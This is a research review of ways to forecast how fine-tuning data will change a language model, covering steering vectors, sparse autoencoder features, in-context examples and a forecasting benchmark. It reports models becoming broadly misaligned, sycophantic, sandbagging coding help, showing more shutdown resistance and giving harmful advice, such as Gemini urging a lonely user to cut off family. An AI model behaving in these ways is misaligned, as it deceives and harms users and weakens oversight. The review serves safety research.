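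Wang, Xu and colleagues estimate the vector in about the simplest way possible, by averaging the activations at the last token of each training example. For n examples, the average at layer l is

h(l) = (1/n) × [h₁(l) + h₂(l) + … + hₙ(l)].

While the untrained model answers test questions, they change its activation a(l) in every layer to

a(l) + α × h(l),

where the number α sets the strength. With a strength of 0.5, an average of (2, 0, 1) would turn an activation of (1, 3, 0) into (2, 3, 0.5). The model answers each question ten times, and the share of answers that show the behavior is the grade 1 forecast.

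The main test used training answers from models instructed to love a target, such as pandas or Ronald Reagan. Both people and language models screened out answers with a recognizable link to the target. For Qwen3-14B, the forecast was close for pandas, far too low for Reagan, and in the wrong direction for New York City.

The method forecast almost the same rise over the untrained model for the panda (12.4 points) and Reagan (12.6 points), but the actual rises were 16.6 and 89 points. The forecasts would have given a developer no reason to worry more about the Reagan data than the panda data. The method's forecast was also much too low on a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, where it predicted 23.2% for the panda and the result was 63.4%.

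Fine-tuning itself seems to destroy the model's preference for New York, which partly explains the method's failure there. When Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on ordinary data without the bias, its preference for New York fell from 75.8% to 0.8%, even lower than after the New York data. The average activation reflects only what is in the data, and the method forecast no notable change for the ordinary data.

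The method is faster than fine-tuning. On a single GPU, each forecast for Qwen3-14B took about 450 seconds, while fine-tuning took between 1,708 and 2,519 seconds. The difference was larger for Gemma-3-12B, where a forecast took roughly 700 seconds and fine-tuning took 5,600 to 7,400. The method also needs little data. The Reagan set has 8,747 examples, but averaging over four of them gave a forecast of 17.6% at the best strength. However, every example in that set carried the bias, and Wang and colleagues expect mixed data to be harder.

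### Choosing the strength

The forecast depends heavily on α, for which Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8. They say in one place that they selected "the best result" and in another that they took the largest strength at which the model stayed coherent. If "best" means closest to the trained model's behavior, choosing α requires training the model first, so the method is no longer a forecast. A developer could apply the coherence rule before training, but it favors the strength at which the behavior shows most, so the forecast will nearly always be an increase. The rule could hardly have predicted the fall in the New York preference.

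Results on safety show how much the choice matters. Wang and colleagues measured how often Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 200 prompts designed to provoke them. They forecast the effect of training on two sets of 100 harmless instructions, one of which included discussions of safety.

| Strength α | Unsafe answers, data with safety topics | Unsafe answers, data without them |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 48.00% | 40.35% |
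| −1 | 46.00% | 41.00% |
| 0 (untrained model) | 40.75% | 40.75% |
| 1 | 43.25% | 46.90% |
| 2 (their forecast) | 47.25% | 52.10% |
| 3 | 0.50% | 1.10% |
| Actual result of training | 41.85% | 44.85% |

A strength of 1 would have been closer for both datasets, whereas the Reagan forecast needed the highest strength possible. At a strength of 3 the model mostly wrote nonsense, so there was little room to go higher. More troubling, for the data with safety topics, subtracting the average made the model about as unsafe as adding it did, so the increase can't simply show where the data would push the model. Random vectors lowered the rate to 35.68%, so the increase isn't the effect of just any disturbance either.

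Wang and colleagues made the same forecast for secure and insecure code. Across all four datasets, their forecasts were off by an average of 4.0 points, compared with 4.2 for a forecast of no change. They forecast more unsafe answers after training on either instruction set than on either code set, but the opposite happened.

A fairer test would choose α on datasets with known outcomes and then keep it fixed for new ones, which would make the forecast grade 2. The results on preferences suggest that one fixed correction wouldn't be enough, because the forecast rise was 75% of the real one for the panda, 14% for Reagan and 131% for the UK.

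### Forecasting many values at once

The method also predicts changes only in the behaviors that a developer thinks to test. *Where do LLM values come from*, a post on LessWrong, points out that Wang and colleagues had to know which behavior to test for. For example, a developer about to train a model on old bird names would have had to think of asking it about the telegraph.

The post instead forecasts which of 265 values will gain or lose most. It covers ordinary fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. For DPO, each pair contributes the activation on the preferred answer minus the activation on the rejected one. For ordinary fine-tuning, each example contributes the activation on the training answer minus the activation on the answer the model would have given by itself.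 The forecast for a value v is

the average over examples of (difference · v's vector),

where v's vector comes from sample answers that express the value. This is also grade 1. Unlike the vectors of Liu and colleagues, which are compared only with each other, these are compared with the training data.

A positive number does not mean that the value will rise, because the value's vector may contain a generic part that most datasets would match. The post therefore only ranks the values, and scores the ranking by its Spearman correlation with the actual changes. The correlations were mostly positive, and activations gave the most consistent signal. On a dataset of buggy code, the forecasts from activations correlated moderately with the changes in values, while a text-embedding model, which represents only the meaning of the text, could not predict them. Using 1% of a dataset gave similar forecasts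 to using all of it.

The post still calls its results "somewhat inconclusive". Many of the 265 values rise and fall together, depending on how readily the model refuses requests, so a method that detected only a change in refusals would rank them fairly well. The forecasts sometimes did better than that, but they missed the size of the changes. Datasets of bad financial, medical and sports advice pointed in nearly the same direction in the space of values, and the trained models ended up with similar values, but the method did not predict how overtly misaligned they would be.

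### Reading preference data as a list of concepts

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) look for the concepts that distinguish the preferred answers in a dataset from the rejected ones, without starting from a fixed list of values. They compare the sparse autoencoder features that are active on the two kinds of answer and use a statistical test to find the features that differ reliably. This gives developers a list of things the model might learn, which they can read before training.

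They explain why such a list should be informative with a standard result about training that maximizes a reward r while penalizing departures from the original model p₀. The best possible final model is

p(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. If the reward is a sum of separate contributions from helpfulness, formality, flattery and so on, each contribution multiplies the probability of an answer. Suppose β is 1 and flattery happens to add 0.7 to the reward. A flattering answer then becomes about twice as probable relative to an equally good plain one, even if nobody meant to reward flattery. The separation into contributions assumes that the concepts are statistically independent, which is doubtful when so many values move together with refusal.

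The method predicted that training on Dolci, a widely used public preference dataset, would have several side effects, including sycophancy and weaker safeguards. Models were indeed easier to trick into giving harmful answers after preference training on Dolci. *Where do LLM values come from* found a similar loss of safety when it tracked OLMo-3-7B through the same stage. It also reports that the concepts identified this way correlate with actual changes in behavior.

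A developer who knows the concepts in advance can also act on them. Bhalla and colleagues subtract a concept's score from the reward, steer the model toward the concept during training so that there is less left to learn, use an inoculation prompt, or filter the data. They tested these countermeasures on Llama-3.1-8B by rewriting 5% of the training data to show a trait such as formality, overconfidence or a habit of mentioning goblins. That was enough to teach the model each trait, and the countermeasures reduced it substantially, although removing individual tokens worked less well for diffuse traits. Because the researchers planted the traits themselves, the experiment tested the countermeasures but not the forecast.

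The list is a grade 1 forecast of what a model may learn, and it gives little information about how broadly the model will apply what it learns. If every preferred answer about tax law is formal, formality will be on the list whether the model becomes formal everywhere or only about tax. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* uses sparse autoencoders to estimate how the effects of fine-tuning transfer to other domains.

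### Which questions will change most

Even a dataset with broad effects changes the answers to some questions much more than others. After Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was trained on insecure code, its answers averaged 79.8 out of 100 for harmlessness when the user wanted to make money quickly, and 99.0 when the question was whom to invite to dinner. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tested whether activations from before fine-tuning could predict such differences.

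They ran each test question through the model without an answer and recorded the last-layer activation a. They chose 150 random directions d and computed (a · d)² for each. They then fit a regression to predict each question's harmlessness score after fine-tuning from these 150 numbers, and tested it on held-out questions. They did this for three combinations of model, training data and question set, each with 320 to 1,414 questions.

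The usual measure of such a fit is R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions explain. Always guessing the average score gives an R² of about 0, and perfect predictions give 1. R² ranged from 0.22 to 0.52. In the best case, the typical error fell from 24.1 points to 16.4, and in the worst from 24.0 to 20.8. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the scores among the questions 200 times, the regression never did as well. Activations from the pretrained model predicted the scores about as well as those from the chat model that the researchers fine-tuned. Some of this may be fairly obvious, because a request for something dangerous leaves more room for a harmful answer than a request for a recipe.

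The regression uses activations from before training, but it is fitted to the fine-tuned model's own scores on other out-of-domain questions. A developer would therefore have to train the model and test it on hundreds of questions before predicting its scores on the rest. That is more information than even grade 3 allows. A regression fitted to one fine-tuned model and applied to another would be grade 2, but Zhang and colleagues fitted and tested each regression on the same model.

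Predicting which questions change is also a different problem from predicting whether a dataset has a broad effect. Suppose that one dataset lowers the scores on three questions from 100 to 90, 70 and 50, and another lowers them to 99, 97 and 95. The same questions are the most affected in both cases, and a separate regression for each dataset could reach an R² of 1, even though the first dataset does serious damage and the second does almost none. The activations on the test questions are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which dataset the developer is about to use. Zhang and colleagues make the related point that if the model's prior activations determined the scores, every narrow dataset would produce nearly the same scores, which doesn't happen. Predicting which questions will change most could still help a developer decide which ones to test first.

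### Overlap between training and test prompts

Zhang and colleagues brought in the training data by comparing its prompts with the test questions. Before fine-tuning, they found the 128 directions along which the activations on the training prompts vary most. They then measured how much of each test question's activation lies along those directions:

overlap = length of the part of a in those directions / length of a,

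after subtracting the training average from a. In the toy model, with a single direction and without the subtraction, the overlap between the finance and medical prompts is 0.9. That is also the fraction of the medical change that reached the finance output.

After fine-tuning, they measured how far each prompt's activation had shifted and tried to rebuild the shifts on the test questions from the main directions of the shifts on the training prompts. At the last token of the prompt, the rebuilt shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9 with the real ones. The similarity was higher for questions that had overlapped more with the training prompts before fine-tuning. In layer 32, halfway through the model, overlap explained 84% of the variation in this similarity, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. Overlap explained only 26% in the last layer, and only 25% in layer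 32 when they averaged over all the tokens of a prompt.

This fits the explanation that side effects come from shared features. Calculating the overlap takes only the untrained model and the training prompts, so a forecast from it would be grade 1. But the overlap predicts a shift in activations, and Zhang and colleagues did not use it to predict how harmful the answers would be. It also doesn't depend on the training answers, so it would have been identical for the OpenAI team's correct and incorrect answers to the same questions, though only the incorrect ones made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. The results come only from 32-billion-parameter Qwen models trained with LoRA.

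### Which parts of the model training will use

*Beyond Static Interpretability* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) forecasts which components of a model will matter most for a task after fine-tuning. The usual way to estimate a component's importance is to calculate how much the model's output would change if the component's activation were replaced with its activation on an altered input. This can be misleading when the model can't yet do the task, because the components that will eventually perform it aren't doing so yet.

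Their solution is a very short trial run, one pass through 1% of the data at 1% of the normal learning rate. This changes the weights from θ to θ + Δθ. They then estimate the result of a change K times as large:

future importance ≈ current importance + ½ × [S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] · KΔθ,

where S measures how fast a component's importance changes as the weights change. The formula averages that rate at the two ends of the path and multiplies it by the distance.

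On four simple tasks with Mistral-7B, 28% to 36% of the 50 highest-ranked components were also among the top 50 after full fine-tuning. Ranking components by their importance in the untrained model gave an overlap of 18% to 24%. The forecast is better, but it still misses most of the components. It falls just outside grade 1 because it requires some training of the target model on the data in question. Nearly all of its information comes from this trial run. Even for the highest-ranked components, the term for current importance was at most a tenth the size of the term calculated from the trial run.

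Choosing K raises the same difficulty as choosing α. Chen and colleagues found the best range for each task by comparing their forecasts with a fully fine-tuned model. Values from 10 to 80 worked for tasks the model initially failed, and values below 10 worked for tasks it could already do fairly well. They suggest predicting K with a small probe, but they trained the probe on the same comparison. Their method also forecasts components rather than behavior, and they did not test whether a trained behavior spreads to other tasks that use the same components.

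### Attention patterns and unfamiliar inputs

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) forecast behavior on unfamiliar inputs, but only for tiny models. They trained 270 of these models from scratch to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules fit the training data equally well. The first accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the second also requires them to nest properly. The training data contained no strings like ")(", which satisfy only the first rule. All the models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, but they disagreed about the unfamiliar ones.

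Li and colleagues used a model's attention heads, the components that determine how much it draws on each earlier token, to forecast which rule it would follow. In some models, a head behaved differently at positions where more parentheses had closed than opened. The presence of such a head on familiar strings predicted the nesting rule with an AUROC of 0.85. Predictions from the training settings alone, such as the number of layers, did better, at 0.95. But for combinations of settings left out of the fit, predictions from the settings fell to 0.54, barely above chance, while predictions from the heads fell only to 0.73. The forecast is grade 3 because it requires a trained model and its activations on familiar inputs.

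One kind of attention head predicted that a model would follow the nesting rule, even though the head itself made the model less likely to do so. When Li and colleagues forced the models to spread their attention evenly, models with this kind of head followed the rule more often. In a second experiment, 79 small language models learned to turn English statements into questions. Attention heads again predicted which grammatical rule a model would apply to unfamiliar sentences, with an AUROC of 0.76, but disabling them made almost no difference. A developer who only wants a forecast can therefore use internal patterns that fail a causal test. However, establishing the correlation requires enough trained models, and few developers will fine-tune a large model dozens of times to get them.

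## Using in-context examples as a stand-in for training

A developer can imitate fine-tuning by putting a few of the training examples in the prompt. The change in the model's answers is a grade 1 forecast of what training on the full dataset would do.

There is some reason to expect in-context examples to work as a stand-in for training. Three examples in a prompt made a pretrained model follow single instructions about as well as fine-tuning did, and six made another model decline questions about made-up entities. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) compared the two approaches on the same models with the same number of examples and found that fine-tuned models can also generalize well to unfamiliar data, which earlier, less careful comparisons had put in doubt. But similar scores don't show that the two approaches change the same things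 in the model.

### The SAE-based transferability score

*SAE as a Crystal Ball*, published in March 2026, uses in-context examples to forecast which school and college subjects a model will get better or worse at after fine-tuning. Its forecast, the SAE-based transferability score (STS), takes two steps. The first finds the sparse autoencoder features that training is likely to change. The researchers run the untrained model on a training question x, once alone and once after two other training questions with their answers. For each feature j they calculate

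shift of j = average over x of [h_j(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, x) − h_j(x)]²,

where h_j is the feature's activation. They keep the 100 features with the largest shifts.

The second step measures how active those features are on questions q from another subject:

STS = average over q of [sum of h_j(q) over the 100 features].

Suppose the first step picks out two features, one for algebra and one for units of measurement. If their average activations are 0.6 and 0.5 on physics questions and 0.1 each on law questions, physics scores 1.1 and law scores 0.2, so the forecast is that physics will change more. In a second version, the researchers put five solved questions from the subject in the prompt and add up the squared changes in the 100 features' activations, instead of the activations.

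To check the first step, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on LIMO, a set of 817 math problems with written reasoning. Of the 100 features that changed most in training, 57 were among the 100 that the in-context examples had shifted most. The autoencoder has 28,672 features, so two random sets of 100 would share fewer than one on average. Zeroing the most changed features lowered the model's math score quickly, while zeroing random features had little effect. The overlap was 62 for a coding dataset and 57 for conversations about health. It was much smaller when they compared the raw entries of the activations, which is their main argument for using an autoencoder.

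They then compared the scores with the changes in accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that covers 14 subjects. The table shows the Pearson correlations after training on LIMO.

| Version of the score | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Changes caused by examples | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The second version also reached 0.77 after Qwen trained on the coding data and 0.71 after it trained on the health data. A simpler forecast for Qwen, based on how similar the model's activations were on the training data and on each subject, reached only 0.11.

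These correlations probably overstate how well the method predicts changes. The researchers used only the subjects with the largest and smallest changes, which a developer could not have identified before training, and leaving out the middle of a range usually raises a correlation. Engineering also fell furthest in all three models, by 9 to 12 points, at least one and a half times as far as any other subject. A single outlier like this can account for much of a Pearson correlation, and a developer who had trained any one of the models could have guessed that engineering would fall in the other two.

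STS also predicts the size of a change but not its direction. After Qwen trained on LIMO, its biology score rose by 1.5 points, which the method treats the same as an equal fall. The researchers defend this by saying that scores fell in nearly every subject. Even the score on the math part of MMLU-Pro fell by 2.9 points, although accuracy on a separate math test rose from 74.7% to 81.3%.

The direction of the change can depend on training settings that don't affect STS, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same data at different learning rates, which set how far each step moves the weights. After one pass, overall accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose from 61.8% to 69.3% at the higher rate but fell to 58.6% at the lower one. A second pass at the lower rate raised it to 69.4%.

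The method did not work for reinforcement learning on math problems. The in-context examples were a poor guide to which features would change, perhaps because the model trains on its own answers instead of the reference answers in the prompt. When the researchers replaced the forecast features with the ones that had actually changed, the correlation became strong again. The second step therefore still worked, but only with features that the developer can't identify until after training.

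A rough ranking of subjects can still be useful. The researchers added 220 engineering and law examples to the LIMO data, divided in proportion to the two subjects' scores, and the model then did about equally well in both. It kept most of its gain on the separate math test, at 80.1%. But these outcomes are all test scores, and the researchers did not try to predict changes in behavior such as flattery or harmful advice. A model's behavior can get much worse while its engineering score stays the same.

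### When prompting and training give different results

A team in Anthropic's fellows program reports that in-context learning is generally a poor approximation of fine-tuning outside the training domain. In their experience, emergent misalignment and some forms of subliminal learning appeared after fine-tuning but not when the same kind of examples were in the prompt. A developer who relied on in-context examples to predict the effects of fine-tuning would have expected these datasets to have narrow effects.

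With facts, in-context examples can instead overestimate how far the effects of training will spread. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash descriptions of fictional celebrities. For some celebrities, the name always came before the description. They then asked the model to name the celebrity that matched a description. With the whole dataset in the prompt, the model was right nearly every time. After fine-tuning, it was almost never right about those celebrities, because it always preferred names that had come after a description in training. The gap was smaller when the facts were part of a larger set of interrelated facts.

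Later work did find emergent misalignment in context, but only in some models. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) credit the first report to Afonin and colleagues and investigate what causes the effect. They presented eight pieces of risky financial advice in two formats. One format showed questions with the bad answers, followed by a new question with its answer left blank. The other presented the same answers as excerpts from documents to consult. The table shows how often each model then gave misaligned answers to a broad set of questions, mostly unrelated to finance.

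| Model | Bad advice as example answers | Bad advice as documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.6% | 0.6% |
| Grok 4.1 | 10.9% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 0% |

The zeros for GPT-5.5, Claude and Qwen3.5 each come from only 32 answers, and a model that gave misaligned answers 9% of the time would still produce none in a sample that size about one time in 20. The Gemini result is much better supported. It held for ten separate sets of examples, and the rate of misaligned answers was still 28.6% on 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, health or crime. In one conversation about loneliness after a move abroad, Gemini advised the user to cut off all contact with friends and family at home.

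The result depends on how the prompt presents the examples as well as on what they contain. When Liu and colleagues told Gemini to continue in the style of the documents, its rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 68%. With harmless documents, the same instruction left the rate at zero. The number of examples also matters. Gemini gave misaligned answers about 40% of the time with two to eight examples but only 8% of the time with 64, as it began to refuse more often. This trend comes from a single set of examples, but a developer who filled the prompt with as much training data as possible might have missed the effect.

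These results largely agree with the fellows team's, since that team worked with small open models. Liu and colleagues found no consistent effect in open Qwen and Mistral models even with 128 examples, and most of these models refused or became incoherent. But when Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned open models on the same kinds of advice in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, several became broadly misaligned, including Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Those two models gave no misaligned answers when the prompt instead presented eight pieces of bad financial advice as example answers.

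The likely reason is that a chat model can detect harmful examples in a prompt and refuse to continue them, whereas fine-tuning raises the probability of the bad answers even if the model would otherwise refuse to give them. If so, in-context examples should be most reliable for behavior that safety training does not oppose, such as following instructions or solving math problems. If in-context examples failed to produce harmful behavior, that would be weak evidence that training on them is safe. Even when they produce it, the result is hard to interpret, because Liu and colleagues did not fine-tune Gemini on the same advice to see whether the two rates match.

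Prompting and training may make a model misaligned on different questions. Li and colleagues used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how far each of 822 questions was from the average of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the model gave more harmful answers to closer questions, with an average Spearman correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. That figure comes from averages over groups of questions, at the layer that gave the best result, so the relationship is weaker for single questions. When they instead prompted the model with an evil persona, distance made no difference. This is only indirect evidence about in-context learning, because the prompt described a persona rather than giving examples.

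The first step of STS might get around refusals because it relies on features instead of answers. A model could refuse to continue the bad advice while the advice still activated the features that training would strengthen. The STS experiments did not test this, and a result from Liu and colleagues is discouraging. In gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, they found a direction that responded specifically to harmful examples combined with an instruction to continue them. Steering against that direction reduced misaligned answers no more clearly than steering along random directions did. A feature that shifts in context may therefore do little to cause the behavior.

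### Training a model to predict its own fine-tuning

The fellows team's remedy is to train the model until its in-context answers match the answers it would give after fine-tuning. They call this meta-learning because each training example is drawn from a fine-tuning experiment. They first fine-tune copies of the model on different datasets and record how each copy answers questions from other domains. Then they prompt the original model with a few examples from one dataset and a question from another domain, and train it to give the fine-tuned copy's answer. The examples might be bad career advice, and the question might be how much to invest. The original model might refuse to answer, but the target answer is to put everything into the stock market.

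They built 100 domains of slightly harmful advice and set aside half of them. The other 50 gave 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs of a training domain and a question domain, and the model learned from these. The test pairs had a new training domain, a new question domain or both. A language model rated the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 100, and the team calculated

error = √(average over pairs of (predicted harmfulness − actual harmfulness)²).

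With Qwen3-4B-Base, the trained forecaster had a lower error than in-context examples without this training on all three kinds of test pair. It also did better than a stronger baseline, which used real answers to the same questions from a copy of the model trained on a different domain. Using that baseline is like training one model on bad advice and assuming that all other bad advice would have the same effect.

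With the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the forecaster did worse than that baseline. But the baseline was nearly perfect, so the domain the small model had trained on hardly mattered, and a forecaster had little to learn. The failure therefore does not show that small models cannot predict the effects of their own fine-tuning.

The method needs dozens of fine-tuning runs before its first forecast, which puts it in grade 2. The team hoped that a model would need less training to predict itself because it already has some knowledge of its own tendencies. They did not compare it with a different model trained on the same records, so the value of self-knowledge is unclear. Models show little sign of self-knowledge without special training. When Chen and colleagues simply asked models to forecast their own failures, the models did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.448. An open model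 that they fine-tuned to forecast other models reached 0.682.

Bad advice is also fairly easy to forecast, because anyone who has seen emergent misalignment a few times can guess that more bad advice will cause more misalignment. The team therefore tried everyday preferences with no obvious connection, such as how a person apologizes and how many books they read. The forecaster did well on these with Qwen3-14B, but many of the links were still guessable. For example, a model trained to say its dream job was being an artist also said it handled stress with creative activities.

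One test used a dataset of former German names of cities, which had made a larger model behave as if it were in early 20th-century Germany. The team asked Qwen3-4B which country suffers most from aggression and which is overly aggressive. After fine-tuning on the city names, the model answered Poland and Germany. With the names only in the prompt, it answered Ukraine and Russia. The trained forecaster, which had learned from unrelated datasets, correctly predicted that the answers would change but named the wrong countries, Belgium and Montenegro.

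The team also wanted to test the method on effects that a person could not guess. They tried nine cases from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, along with new datasets about historical figures, broad personas and character traits. None produced a surprising effect in models of up to 14 billion parameters, so the team could not run this test. They suspect their models were too small.

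Size may matter for those datasets, but training small models can have surprising side effects too. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* found its 6,575 datasets by fine-tuning a model with only 1.7 billion parameters on about 150 examples at a time. Of these datasets, 72% also increased the same behavior in all five other models tested, which had 1 to 14 billion parameters. Among the most surprising datasets, 53% did. The researchers suggest using the collection to train models that predict the effects of training. However, the increases are often small, and some did not recur when the researchers repeated the fine-tuning on the same data, so a fair test of these predictive models would need several training runs for each dataset.

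## Forecasting by reading the training data

A person or a language model can also read the training data and predict how it will change a model's behavior. This needs no access to activations, so it works for closed models, and careful developers already do it informally. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* tested this method. Machine learning researchers read some of its datasets and guessed which of eight behaviors each one would increase. Most datasets increased several, so a random guess was right half the time on average. The researchers were right 63% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time.

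The model's score is inflated. When it missed the behavior a dataset was designed to produce, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which two thirds of the datasets happened to increase. If only the intended behavior counts as correct, the model still scored far higher than the researchers, 57% to 21%, with chance at 12.5%.

### AlignmentForecastBench

Forecasting a side effect is easier when the forecaster already knows that the dataset has one. A developer usually doesn't know, and has to predict whether there will be one. Chen and colleagues test this in AlignmentForecastBench (September 2026), the benchmark of 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes.

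Ten of the datasets each contain 1,000 answers that show one failure in one field, such as sycophantic business advice, or coding help that is deliberately worse than the assistant could give (sandbagging). Chen and colleagues kept only answers that an AI safety monitor did not flag, so the flaws are fairly subtle. Six more datasets contain harmless questions and answers. The other 16 come from two public collections of chat data, Dolci and UltraChat, and bad examples make up between zero and half of each dataset.

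Each failure mode has 200 multiple-choice questions, and one of the four options shows the failure. A model answers every question 20 times before fine-tuning and 20 times after. Chen and colleagues say that the failure "emerged" if the rise in bad answers passes two tests. It must be statistically significant across the 200 questions (p < 0.05 on a one-sided Wilcoxon test, which compares each question with itself). It must also exceed a floor set by harmless training:

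floor = average rise after harmless training + K × standard deviation of those rises.

They measure these rises on the six harmless datasets and choose K for each model so that no more than about 5% of harmless runs would exceed the floor. Suppose harmless training raises a model's sycophancy by 0.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and K is 2. The floor is then 0.5 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.3 points, so a rise of 1 point doesn't count. The floor is close to zero for very stable models. As a result, 15% of the emerged failures outside the harmless datasets are rises of less than one point, which few users would notice.

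Chen and colleagues fitted their forecaster on 12 weaker models and 20 datasets, then tested it on the five strongest models trained on nine other datasets, which gave 426 cases. This imitates the situation of a developer who has records from older models and wants to train a new one on new data. But six of the nine test datasets are versions of UltraChat, and all the bad examples in the nine show either sycophancy or sandbagging, so the data is less varied than a reader might expect from the number of cases.

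### Four signals and one formula

The forecaster combines four numbers:

- The base rate is how often the failure emerged in the training runs on record. Some failures are much more common than others, whatever the data.
- Coherence is how consistently and deliberately the data pushes toward the failure in question. GPT-5 samples 100 to 200 of a dataset's 1,000 examples and writes a short report on any bad patterns and how common they are. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reads the report and some raw examples, and gives a score from 0 to 100 for each failure mode. The forecaster uses the average of five such readings.
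- Breadth is the dataset's highest coherence score on any of the failure modes. The idea comes from emergent misalignment.
- Prior tendency is how often the target model picks the bad option before fine-tuning.

A logistic regression turns these into a probability. Each signal is first rescaled to the number of standard deviations above or below its average in the training records. The formula multiplies each rescaled signal by a fitted weight and adds the results to a constant, which gives a total z. The forecast is then

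p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Chen and colleagues fitted the weights below. The signal values are invented to represent a dataset that pushes a model fairly hard toward a fairly common failure.

| Signal | Invented value | Fitted weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Coherence | 1.0 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Breadth | 1.2 | 2.40 | 2.88 |
| Prior tendency | −0.5 | −0.19 | 0.10 |
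| Constant | | | −1.97 |
| Total (z) | | | 0.99 |

With z at 0.99, the forecast is 73%. For a clean dataset with a coherence of −1.0 and a breadth of −1.2, the forecast is 2%. Raising the model's prior tendency from −0.5 to 0.5 lowers the first forecast only from 73% to 69%.

Coherence has a negative weight because it is nearly the same signal as breadth, which is the largest of the coherence scores (the correlation between the two signals is 0.97). The regression gives one of them too much weight and corrects with the other, so the negative weight doesn't mean that a stronger push toward a failure makes it less likely. When Chen and colleagues removed coherence and refitted the formula, the forecasts were about as good as before.

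### How good the forecasts are

The table compares the methods on the same test set. Some of them also use results from other training runs.

| Forecast | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Target models predicting their own failures | 0.448 |
| Frontier models that read 100 examples | 0.48–0.65 |
| Open model fine-tuned on past outcomes | 0.682 |
| Base rate of the failure alone | 0.713 |
| Frontier models also shown how weaker models changed on the same data | 0.72–0.76 |
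| Base rate and prior tendency | 0.736 |
| All four signals | 0.801 |

Frontier models forecast poorly when asked directly. The best of the 17, Claude Opus 4.6, did worse than the base rate, which ignores the dataset. Forecasts were no better when a model saw 200 or 350 examples than when it saw 100. The formula's probabilities are also closer to the observed frequencies, differing by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 11 or 12 for the frontier models.

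Most of the formula's advantage over chance comes from signals that don't require reading the training data. The base rate and prior tendency alone reach an AUROC of 0.736, and the two reading signals add about 0.06. Reading helps more when a developer wants to know which of several datasets will cause a particular failure. The base rate is then the same for every dataset, so it can't rank them, and its AUROC is exactly 0.5. Adding prior tendency raises the AUROC to 0.70, and adding the reading signals raises it to 0.79.

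Breadth is the more useful of the two. Across datasets, it correlated at 0.79 with the number of failure modes that emerged. A dataset that causes one failure usually causes several, so a developer who sees strong signs of any failure should test for the others too.

On its own, the model's prior tendency predicts worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.41. Models that developed a given failure had started with slightly lower rates of it, mostly because the scoring counts the rise from the starting rate, so a higher start leaves a smaller measured rise. The models had plenty of room to rise, since they picked the bad option only about 3% of the time before training. Chen and colleagues treat prior tendency as the nearest substitute for injecting the data's average activation, which they say they could not do with closed models. That limit applies to only one of their five test models, since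 the other four have open weights, and prior tendency is a poor substitute because it doesn't use the training data.

The result holds across different choices of held-out models and datasets. Over 200 random splits, the median AUROC was 0.82, with a range of 0.71 to 0.90. That range is wide enough that a developer who tried the method on one small batch of new datasets could easily get an AUROC well above or below 0.80.

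### Why the dataset matters most

Chen and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in outcomes each factor explains. The failure mode explains 8%, the dataset 33% and the model 19%. The remaining 40% comes from particular pairings of dataset and model, or from noise.

The dataset is therefore the most useful single thing for a developer to know about a planned training run. Replacing a harmless health dataset with sycophantic business advice would usually matter more than replacing one model with another. Exactly how much each explains depends on the benchmark, whose datasets range from entirely harmless to entirely corrupted. The choice of dataset would presumably explain much less among ten similar customer-service datasets.

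Training on insecure code, a familiar example from that 40%, made GPT-4o broadly misaligned but left most open models unaffected. The formula can barely represent this difference because, for a given dataset and failure mode, three of its four signals are the same for every model and the fourth has little effect on the forecast. Chen and colleagues describe their forecaster as mostly an estimate of how hazardous a dataset is. That estimate is enough to decide which datasets need a closer look, but not to decide which of two models can safely be trained on one.

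The forecaster has also been tested only on datasets of about 1,000 examples and only with supervised fine-tuning, so the results may not carry over to reinforcement learning or to collections of a million examples. Chen and colleagues suggest using breadth to warn of failures with no past record, but they haven't tested this. The outcome is always a choice among four written options, which may not match what a model does in conversation.

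### Filtering data by forecast

The last of these limits appeared when they used the forecasts to clean training data. In each round, the system forecasts which failures will emerge. A language model then reads every example with the forecast and the reasons for it, and removes examples that show those failures. Cleaning continues until no forecast exceeds the level for harmless data.

They first tested the classifier on a known mixture of 500 harmless examples, 250 examples of sycophantic business advice and 250 of sandbagged coding help. It caught 2% of the sandbagging without the forecast and 21% with it. Part of the gap came from the wording of the instructions, which described overconfidence better than laziness. Neutral wording raised the rate without the forecast from 2% to 9%. Even the best version missed most of the sandbagging, probably because a mediocre answer to a coding question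 looks like an ordinary answer.

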